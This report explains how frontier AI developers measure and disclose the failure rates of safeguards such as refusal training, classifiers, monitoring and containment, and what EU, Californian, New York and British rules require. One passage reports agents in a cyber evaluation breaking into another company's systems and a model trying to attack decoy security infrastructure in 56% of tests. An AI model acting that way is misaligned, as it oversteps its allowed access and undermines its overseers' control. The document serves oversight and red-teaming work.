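# Reporting the reliability and failure probability of AI safety mitigations to regulators

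## What does a report on a mitigation's reliability say?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their newest models can find unknown flaws in software and answer advanced questions in biology, and some of that ability would help a person planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers therefore use mitigations, often called safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to make such harm less likely or less severe. Any of these measures can fail, and one question in AI governance is whether developers should have to tell public authorities how likely that is. The answer depends partly on what such a report would contain.

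The authorities are new to the work. In Europe, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, including how they apply mitigations. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, which tests models and mitigations but does not regulate them. Several developers began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve covered mitigations for models in use, and eleven covered theft of the model.

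### The main kinds of mitigation

RUSI (2026), the British defence and security institute, uses "model" to mean the trained neural network and "system" to mean a product that integrates it. Refusal training works on the model. The developer trains it on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals, then rewards it for declining similar requests, using ratings from people or other AI systems. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, points out the weakness of this method, which is that it changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability.

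Classifiers usually run alongside the model. Each one reads a user's request or the model's answer, scores how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks it when the score passes a threshold the developer has chosen. In usage monitoring, software and sometimes human reviewers search the records of many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. The developer can then suspend an account or alert the police. Monitoring mainly detects problems, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out, so it reduces harm only if somebody responds properly and in time.

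Account controls determine who may use which capabilities, for example by reserving the riskier ones for researchers whose identity the developer has verified. Containment restricts agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by running code and using tools. The developer runs the agent in an isolated computing environment, limits its access to the network, and may require a person's approval before certain actions. In August 2026 OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted tool access and sandboxed execution among its controls for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It also listed encryption of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitors. For that reason *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds security against theft to its other mitigations,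 and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes deployed models' mitigations as effective only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

Developers use these measures in layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection against malicious users, plus separate monitors that check the model's own reasoning and actions. A reliability figure may therefore apply to one layer or to all of them together, and the two figures can differ widely. The Frontier Model Forum sees value in testing both, because testing a single layer locates the weak component and testing the whole system can expose flaws that appear only when the components work together.

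### Failure and circumvention

Safety engineers distinguish between a guard that breaks and one that somebody defeats. According to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards that Ziosi and colleagues cite, even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated". A classifier that misclassifies a plainly worded harmful request has failed without anyone trying to defeat it, and so has a monitor that an engineer misconfigured. Circumvention is the kind of failure in which a person or the model itself gets past the mitigation.

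If traffic stays much the same, last month's rate of unprovoked failures is a fair guide to next month's. The rate of circumvention also depends on who is attacking. A rate measured against casual users is a poor guide to how a mitigation would hold up against a well-funded group, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that a mitigation can lose effectiveness after release as attackers develop new methods. A circumvention rate therefore needs to be reported with a threat model, which states who or what the mitigation must withstand, and with what skill, access and resources. According to the Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have. A failure rate from such a test may well overstate the rate in ordinary use, but readers can't tell unless they know the test conditions.

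The model itself can also try to circumvent a mitigation. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production mitigations, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These percentages measure how often a model attempts a circumvention, but a report on containment should arguably give how often containment would stop such an attempt.

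### Four quantities and one invented classifier

A report could use "reliability" to mean at least four different numbers. The first is the failure probability per attempt, which is the chance that the mitigation fails in a single case it was meant to cover. When the cases are test attacks, the measured share that got through is the attack success rate. The second is the effort to circumvent, which is the money, time or skill that testers needed to get past the mitigation. The third, for a monitor or classifier, is the miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases it overlooks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The fourth is the chance of at least one serious failure in a period such as a year.

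Suppose a classifier screens ten million requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. It misses 2% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

| Quantity | Value | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per attempt | 2% | None |
| Effort to circumvent | About four hours of work on average | Five minutes per attempt, attempts independent |
| Miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate | 2% at 0.5% | None |
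| Chance of at least one serious failure in a year | About 11% | One miss in 2,000 is serious, misses independent |

The 1,000 harmful requests yield about 20 misses a month (chance alone would move the count between roughly 11 and 29). If a determined user makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 64%, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that the mitigation fails on a single attempt. An official who took the reported 2% for the chance that this user gets through would underestimate it by a factor of about thirty.

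Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. If the classifier always misses the same 2% of requests, repeating one request 50 times gives the same result each time, and the user's chance of success stays at 2%. A user who learns from each refusal may do better than 64%. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on nearly any harmful request, will rarely fail after that, but their success barely changes an average over all users.

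This is the main reason to measure effort directly. The invented attacker needs 50 attempts on average, or a little over four hours at five minutes each, but a real attacker's progress may not follow that arithmetic. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) of the research organisation FAR.AI reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search for each model and risk domain. Where the search found none, it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost, related to the confidence bounds used for failure rates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a separate cost curve for each tester. That seems right, because a single average would obscure the difference between a novice and an expert, which threat models usually depend on.

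The miss rate depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses for blocking a request. Raising the invented classifier's threshold might cut false alarms from 0.5% to 0.05% of harmless requests, or from about 50,000 a month to 5,000, but increase the miss rate from 2% to 10%. Both pairs of rates would be accurate for the same software. A developer could test at the strict setting and operate at the lenient one, and would have commercial reasons to do so. OpenAI concedes that the checks on Astra may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. The strict setting would also give human reviewers more work, since the invented classifier raises about 51 false alarms there for every harmful request it catches.

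The yearly chance of a serious failure depends on facts that testing the classifier can't provide, such as the volume of harmful traffic and the share of misses that are serious. A miss is serious if it gives usable help to someone able and willing to act on it. At 20 misses a month, there are 240 a year. If one miss in 2,000 is serious, the chance of at least one serious failure in the year is about 11%. If harmful traffic grows tenfold and the classifier stays the same, that chance rises to about 70%.

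Published figures seldom come with enough context to convert one quantity into another. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to a fall in the failure rate from 41% to 8.5% per request. These figures cover only the refusal layer, tested on attacks that OpenAI selected, and they do not measure how many hours an expert would need to jailbreak the model or how many harmless requests it refused. Raw counts are even harder to interpret. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers, but calculating a failure probability from that total also requires the number of attempts.

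### Reliability and residual risk

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains once all mitigations are in place. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which Ziosi and colleagues rely, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a mitigation's failure probability is only one factor in it. For one type of attacker, residual risk is roughly the number of harmful attempts in a period multiplied by the failure probability per attempt, the chance that a successful attempt leads to actual harm, and the size of that harm.

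The model's capability affects the last two terms. A classifier that misses 2% of requests may be adequate for a model that can only repeat a textbook, while one that misses 0.5% may be inadequate for a model that can guide a novice through every step. The second classifier is four times as reliable, but the system it protects could still be far more dangerous. A developer that keeps its mitigations the same while releasing a more capable model can therefore correctly report unchanged reliability and a higher residual risk.

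The terms also affect one another. A mitigation with a reputation for being easy to beat probably attracts more attempts. The *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that people stopped by one model's defences could look for another model that will help them. How much harm a refusal prevents therefore depends partly on other companies' mitigations, which the reporting developer does not control and may know little about.

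Some developers and outside researchers have nonetheless begun to estimate residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes models that combine test data on robustness and effort with expert estimates of how many adversaries exist, what resources they have and how long they would persist. Google DeepMind's framework, as excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, likewise combines evidence of a mitigation's efficacy with "expert-driven estimates of other parameters". Another laboratory could in principle repeat an attack test, but it has no comparable way to check an estimate of how many people would like to make a biological weapon. A regulator that received only the final risk figure could not tell whether a low value came from strong mitigations or from optimistic assumptions about adversaries. This is a reason to report reliability separately, even though the public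 ultimately cares about residual risk.

### What Kolt and colleagues would have developers report

An influential early design for reporting to governments, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), contains no such number. It sorts the information that developers could disclose into three categories. The first, development and deployment, covers training runs, model capabilities and current or expected applications, and would go only to governments. The second, risks and harms, covers safety evaluation results, incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The third is mitigations. The second and third would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute information of their own. The paper also discusses obstacles such as legal liability and misreporting, and possible remedies.

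The mitigation category has two entries. Under "model alignment and safeguards", a developer would explain in detail its alignment techniques, steps against misuse, safety evaluations and monitoring procedures. Under "organizational risk management", it would describe security standards, staff and customer screening, audits and internal reviews, "including circumstances in which such procedures were not effective or were not adopted".

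That clause is the closest the category comes to covering failure, but a developer could satisfy it without reporting a failure probability. It applies to organisational procedures, so on a plain reading it does not cover refusal training or classifiers. It calls for circumstances, which a developer could supply as a narrative, for example that customer screening let three unsuitable accounts through in March. Without the number of unsuitable applicants, a regulator could not tell whether the procedure was excellent or useless. A procedure that the developer never adopted has no failure rate, so its absence, though important to a regulator, is a different kind of information.

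Kolt and colleagues' category of risks and harms contains more useful information. It includes the results of red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) and of bounty programmes that pay outsiders to find weaknesses. They suggest that developers document safety evaluations with the underlying code and data, and their biosecurity example adds the size and skills of the testing team, which is part of what a threat model requires. A technically strong agency could calculate attack success rates from this information, but it would have to do the work itself, and the developer would not have committed to any figure.

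At least one developer's internal procedure goes further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls for a way to measure the efficacy of each safeguard and for "an efficacy threshold". Kolt and colleagues, writing earlier, expected policymakers to keep refining their responses as evaluation and reporting practices changed. A government that wanted their entry on safeguards to state reliability would need to request the failure rate, the number and kind of attempts used to measure it, the threat model, and the false-alarm rate at which the developer actually runs the mitigation.

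## What must developers already tell regulators about mitigations?

The European Union, California and New York all have laws requiring developers to disclose information about their mitigations, but none requires them to report the probability that a mitigation will fail. Developers must describe their mitigations and report at least some of what their assessments found. In the EU, they must also describe the mitigations' limitations. The EU rules require the most disclosure, and an official with a complete report under them could probably calculate some failure rates. Britain has no such law, although a parliamentary committee called for one in November 2026.

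### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread across the EU market. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by simulated attack, and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it gives little detail on how. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) supplies that detail in its safety and security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act. Developers that do not sign must show compliance by other means.

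Signatories must produce a standing framework and, for each model, a Model Report. They must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report justifies the decision to release the model, describes its mitigations and gives its evaluation results. If the model is among the developer's most capable, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months.

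The AI Office may let a developer that acts in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer must meanwhile supply an interim report giving its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and any changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not contain the description of mitigations or the test results, so for about three weeks after release the Office could have the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable without most of the evidence for it.

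### Are numerical estimates required?

Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The Code allows quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates, so a developer can comply in words, without stating a percentage. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros.

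Signatories must use risk estimation methods that are at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what the industry accepts as best practice. If numerical estimation became clearly superior, the AI Office might argue that a one-word score no longer met this standard. That argument looks weak at present, because the measure that sets this requirement lists qualitative scores among its examples.

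Even a numerical estimate under this measure would describe the risk of harm, not the reliability of a mitigation. However, the Model Report must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning that evaluators have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. Suppose a developer estimated the yearly probability of some harm at 4% for the fully elicited model and 0.2% with mitigations. The AI Office could infer that the developer thinks its mitigations cut the probability by 95%, and could ask which tests support that. If the developer wrote "high" and "low" instead, the Office would learn only that the developer thinks the mitigations help.

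### Acceptable risk and the safety margin

The Code lets each developer define how much risk is acceptable. The developer must set measurable tiers for the risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must base these tiers on the model's capabilities and may add other measures, including risk estimates. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

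This decision must include a safety margin. The margin must account for changes in the risk itself, such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, and for errors in the assessment. On errors, the Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which comes close to requiring developers to consider calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The margin must also account for uncertainty about the mitigations, for example because someone might circumvent, deactivate or subvert them.

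A signatory therefore can't assume that its mitigations will work. But the Code requires only that the size of the margin be "appropriate", and gives no unit for expressing it. One developer might require its classifier to withstand twice the effort it expects from attackers. Another might release a model only if the risk would be tolerable with its strongest mitigation switched off. The Code wouldn't help an official decide which of these margins is larger.

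The Model Report must give details of the margin and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for release would no longer hold. These conditions could be quite informative if they are specific. For instance, a developer might write that its case depends on no outside tester finding a universal jailbreak in less than 100 hours of work. The AI Office would then know how much effort the developer assumes it takes to circumvent the mitigations, and could check later whether the condition still held. The Office would learn almost nothing if the developer wrote only that its case depends on the mitigations remaining effective.

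### What must developers report about attacks and limitations?

Signatories must apply safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release the model. The Code's examples of such pressure include fine-tuning attacks, which alter the model itself, and jailbreaking. The Code sets no maximum attack success rate. The developer decides whether its mitigations are sufficient by judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

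The Code's appendix on evaluations is more demanding. It requires broader and deeper tests of a mitigation the more a developer's case for release depends on it. A developer that calls a model safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge may need to test its classifiers only lightly, but one that admits the model has this knowledge and relies on classifiers for safety must test them thoroughly. The tests must take account of how far the mitigations work as planned, how far anyone has got past them, and "the probability that the effectiveness of their mitigations will change in the future". This is the only place where the Code applies the word "probability" to mitigations. If a classifier misses 2% of harmful requests and has a 30% chance of becoming worse within a year, the word refers to the 30%.

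Signatories must include in the Model Report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. They must describe how they ran and scored each evaluation and provide at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs, or more if the AI Office asks. The appendix treats tests of mitigations as part of model evaluation, so a measured attack success rate seems to belong in the report whenever the case for release depends on the mitigation. The Office could then estimate the probability of failure under the conditions of that test, but it might not have a confidence bound. The Code mentions sufficiently large samples and measures of statistical significance as possible signs of a valid evaluation, but signatories may show validity in other ways.

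The threat model is much clearer for theft than for misuse. Signatories must define which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, and these must include outside groups that no state backs. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as equivalent to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to the developer. For misuse, evaluators must match the relevant attackers' ability to draw out a model's capabilities, but each developer identifies those attackers from its own risk scenarios. Attack success rates in two Model Reports may therefore measure defences against quite different attackers.

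The Model Report must describe all the safety mitigations in place, explain how they meet the robustness requirement, and describe their limitations. As an example of a limitation, the Code says that training on samples of undesirable behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. The example describes a type of limitation but does not give a rate, and a developer that described all its limitations this way would seem to comply. The corresponding list for security measures does not mention limitations separately, although a developer must explain how those measures meet its security goal. The report also covers, at a high level, new mitigations that the developer intends to add to future versions.

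The public receives much less information than the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report, with high-level descriptions of the results and the mitigations, where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information. Smaller companies may also give less detail in the Model Report itself.

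### What can the Commission enforce?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to mitigate a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

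These powers make the Code's omission of failure probabilities less important in practice. If the Commission needs a failure rate to judge whether a developer complies with the Act, it can request one, along with the test conditions and the false-alarm rate. But if the developer had never measured the rate, the Commission would have to run its own tests. A request also produces only one developer's answer at one time, whereas a standing duty to report in a fixed format would give officials comparable figures for every model.

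### California and New York

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American developers training the largest models to report red-team results and related safety measures to the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the main American duties now come from the states.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its most extensive duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it uses mitigations, how it reviews whether they are adequate before a model's release or extensive internal use, and how it uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness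 of mitigations". The statute does not require the framework to include the results of these assessments, and it does not prescribe a method or a minimum level of effectiveness.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer that measured an attack success rate in these assessments might well include it. It could instead write that it had tested its mitigations and found the remaining risk acceptable, and a court would probably accept this as a summary. Unlike the European rules, SB 53 does not require developers to describe limitations. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national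 security if they explain the redactions.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They matter because a model used only internally needs no transparency report, even though it may be the company's most capable and may run with fewer mitigations than a public product. The statute doesn't specify what the summaries must contain about containment or monitoring. As the statute is worded, a developer that had made no assessment would have nothing to summarise.

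California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A precise failure rate is easier to prove false than a general assurance, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish the assurance instead.

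The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of this with provisions modelled on SB 53. Under the amended act, large developers must publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risk, including their mitigations, and report serious incidents to the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to keep detailed test records would have been more useful than a specialised supervisor to anyone trying to estimate a failure rate.

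Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind California's approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to make this choice easier by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

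Whether this works depends heavily on how much evidence companies disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the frameworks' level of detail among the design choices California still has to make. They also conclude that the state needs stronger capacity to evaluate models, sufficient information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could automate AI research. Of these needs, evaluation capacity bears most directly on mitigations, because a state without skilled evaluators might be told that a classifier stops 99% of attacks and have no way to judge whether the attacks were a strong test.

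On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for new laws that would go further than SB 53. The state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. As Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown of a model. A state standard could set a required level of reliability for mitigations, which SB 53 leaves to each company.

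### What did the House of Commons committee find missing?

Britain has considerable expertise in testing mitigations but no legal right to developers' own results. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report published on 18 November 2026, calls the AI Security Institute's work invaluable but points out that the Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Developers do not have to give the Institute access to a model before release or tell it about incidents. There is also no guaranteed response when the Institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

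The committee identifies ten gaps in the British arrangements, starting with the lack of any definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

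Without a public limit, an official can't tell whether a reported failure rate is low enough. Suppose ministers decided that the yearly chance of a serious failure, 11% for the invented classifier described earlier, must not exceed 1%. With the same traffic and the same share of serious misses, the classifier could miss only about 0.17% of harmful requests instead of 2%. If ministers set no limit, the developer decides whether 11% is acceptable, and another developer might reasonably decide differently.

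Another of the ten gaps is the lack of safety evidence before release. The committee recommends mandatory safety assessments, independently scrutinized, before developers deploy high-risk systems. The Society for Computers & Law reports that developers would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's safeguards, capabilities or use would trigger a new assessment. That would cover a developer that loosened its classifier's threshold after release to reduce false alarms, even if the model stayed the same.

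A developer required to substantiate its claims still need not report a failure probability. A developer that claimed only to have "strong safeguards" might satisfy the duty with a description and some test results, while one that claimed to block 99% of attacks would have to defend that figure. Unless the law also specified which claims developers must make, it could encourage vague ones.

The British government has not adopted the committee's plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told another parliamentary committee that developers must be transparent with governments and the public. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* lists this among his four proposed guardrails, along with oversight by independent experts. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign an agreement on AI in November 2027.

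The table compares the duties as they stood at the end of November 2026. "Not expressly" means that the rules do not name the information, though a developer might include it under a broader heading.

| Regime | Description of mitigations | Test results | Known limitations | Failure probability | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Yes | Yes, all relevant evaluation results | Yes, for safety mitigations | Permitted, not required | AI Office in full; the public in summary where necessary |
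| California, SB 53 (large developers) | Yes, in the framework | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Not expressly | Not required | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, in the framework | Summaries, on the Californian model | Not expressly | Not required | The public; Department of Financial Services |
| United Kingdom | No legal duty | Voluntary cooperation only | No legal duty | No legal duty | AI Security Institute, where developers cooperate |

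## How does reporting reliability differ from reporting plans?

Developers must report on both mitigations that are already running and mitigations they only plan to build. They can measure how often a working classifier fails, but if the classifier is unfinished, they can only forecast whether it will be ready on time and how well it will work. Measurements and forecasts need different evidence, and the law treats errors in them differently.

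### The stages of a mitigation

A mitigation can pass through five stages, and each lets a developer report something new. The order can vary, and developers often attack a mitigation before releasing it. Many mitigations never build up a long record because their developers soon replace them.

| Stage | What the developer can report | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Forecasts of the delivery date and of performance | Whether the mitigation will exist, and how it will fail |
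| Built | Failure and false-alarm rates on prepared test cases | Performance with real traffic |
| In operation | Share of traffic covered, interruptions, blocked requests, false alarms | Most of the misses |
| Tested under attack | Attack success rate and effort to circumvent, for a stated threat model | Performance against attackers unlike the testers |
| Proven in use | Known failures over a long period, with the volume of use | Failures that nobody noticed, and future attacks |

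Engineers can measure a classifier's failure rate before deploying it by running it on requests that experts have labelled as harmful or harmless. Deployment adds only limited evidence about that rate. The developer can count the requests the classifier blocks and check a sample for false alarms, but a harmful request that gets through looks like ordinary traffic unless somebody searches for it. Even a year without a known failure might mean that the classifier is excellent, that few people attacked it, or that the developer is bad at noticing failures.

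Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse went through several of these stages in public. In October 2024, Anthropic published "non-binding descriptions" of its plans, which remain in the update log of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). It planned four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring classifiers, and detection of jailbreaks after the fact. It activated the safeguards in May 2025. An official who read the plan in October would have learned which layers to expect, but not how often any of them would fail.

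The same document lists security controls that Anthropic planned to implement. It adds that many were already in place but doesn't identify which. For example, the list includes fake model weights as bait for intruders, but a reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic had already deployed them or only planned to.

### A forecast of 37%

Suppose a developer plans to put a new classifier into operation by 1 June. It estimates a 70% chance of delivering on time, and expects the classifier to stop 90% of harmful attempts. If the classifier is late and no other mitigation covers those attempts, all of them will succeed. The forecast failure probability per attempt on 1 June is therefore

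0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37

or 37%. Today the failure probability is 100%, because the classifier does not exist.

If the developer reported only "failure probability: 37%", an official might conclude that the mitigation already stops 63% of attempts. The figure wouldn't describe 1 June well either. Out of 1,000 attempts that day, about 100 would succeed if the classifier was running, and all 1,000 if it wasn't. The forecast implies 370, which is a weighted average of those two outcomes, so no attack test could confirm it.

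The merged figure also leads to wrong answers when used in further calculations. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts on 1 June, an official who treats 37% as an ordinary failure rate would put the chance of at least one success at 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%. The correct figure is about 76%, because the attacker is certain to succeed if the classifier is late, which has a 30% chance, and has a 65% chance of success if it is running. The official's calculation is wrong because a delay affects all ten attempts.

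Keeping the two parts separate also helps a regulator choose a remedy. If the main worry is delay, the regulator can forbid release until the classifier is running. That removes the 30% chance of no protection at release and leaves a failure probability of 10%, if the performance forecast is right. Waiting for delivery doesn't address concerns about how well the classifier will perform.

The two parts can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that by April engineers have built the classifier, and 75 of 500 test attacks get past it. The developer can now replace its forecast of 10% with a measured 15%. If it has also become 90% confident of the delivery date, the combined forecast for June falls from 37% to 23.5% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15). An official who saw only the combined figures would see an improvement and miss that the classifier lets through 50% more attacks than its designers expected.

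### Planned measures in the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) mixes plans with present facts in one document and separates them in another. It requires a signatory's framework to describe "implemented and planned processes and measures" at a high level, but does not require the signatory to mark which are which. A sentence such as "our approach combines classifiers with monitoring of agents" would meet this requirement whether or not the monitoring was running yet.

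The Model Report is clearer because it covers implemented and intended mitigations in separate parts. A signatory also can't use plans to make up for missing protection at release, because if it finds the risks unacceptable, it must act and then reassess them before proceeding.

According to a recital, the AI Office will understand signatories' information about future developments as "subject to change". This probably makes developers more willing to share tentative plans, but it also makes the plans harder to rely on. However, updates to the Model Report include a changelog, so an official could check whether the mitigations a developer planned in one report are listed as implemented in the next.

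The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They may give this estimate as a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The Code does not require a similar estimate for the delivery of mitigations. The AI Office might therefore learn that a developer estimates a 40% chance of a dangerous new capability by March, without learning how likely the corresponding mitigation is to be ready.

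### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, Anthropic reports plans and present facts in separate documents. The plans go in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for improving mitigations. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and does not treat them as hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it meets them.

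Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on the current state of its public models and some internal ones. Each report must cover the threat models, the evidence on capabilities, the mitigations and their effectiveness, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and disclose missed Roadmap goals and noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss how effective the mitigations are, but doesn't require it to give a failure rate.

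The separation was looser at first. Under version 3.0, Risk Reports were to cover the mitigations "we are implementing", which could be finished or unfinished. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic changed this to mitigations it has implemented as of a "coverage date", no more than 30 days before publication. An outside reviewer can check such a claim against the company's records for that date. Both versions also allow for mitigations that Anthropic plans "to implement shortly", so a Risk Report may still contain some plans.

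Anthropic (2026) publishes its Roadmap with a dated log of each goal's outcome. By October 2026, it had met one goal more than two months early by building an automated system to attack its own safeguards. It postponed the first phase of its long-term security research from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this phase, although it had done little work on the matching physical security controls. It retired an alignment goal after testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

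A regulator could use such a log to judge how much to trust a forecast like the 70% in the example. But Anthropic does not attach probabilities to its goals, so nobody can yet check its calibration. Several of the goals it met were to write a report or start a project, which is easier than delivering a mitigation that works. Williams and Freund also point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research institute GovAI, that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

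Even a clear success may reveal little about reliability. Anthropic compared its automated attack system with people who had competed for bounties to break its biological weapons classifiers. In 24 comparisons across three generations of classifiers, the system won 23 and tied one. This is good evidence that Anthropic's testing has improved, but it doesn't show how often the classifiers fail. Better testers may well measure a higher attack success rate on the same classifier.

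### The earlier pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy used a rule to connect plans to present facts. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had implemented measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Under this rule, a delay to the classifier in the example would also delay the model, so the public would never face the model unprotected. Such rules were common. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

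Version 3.0 dropped the general pledge. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that a company acting alone might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards.

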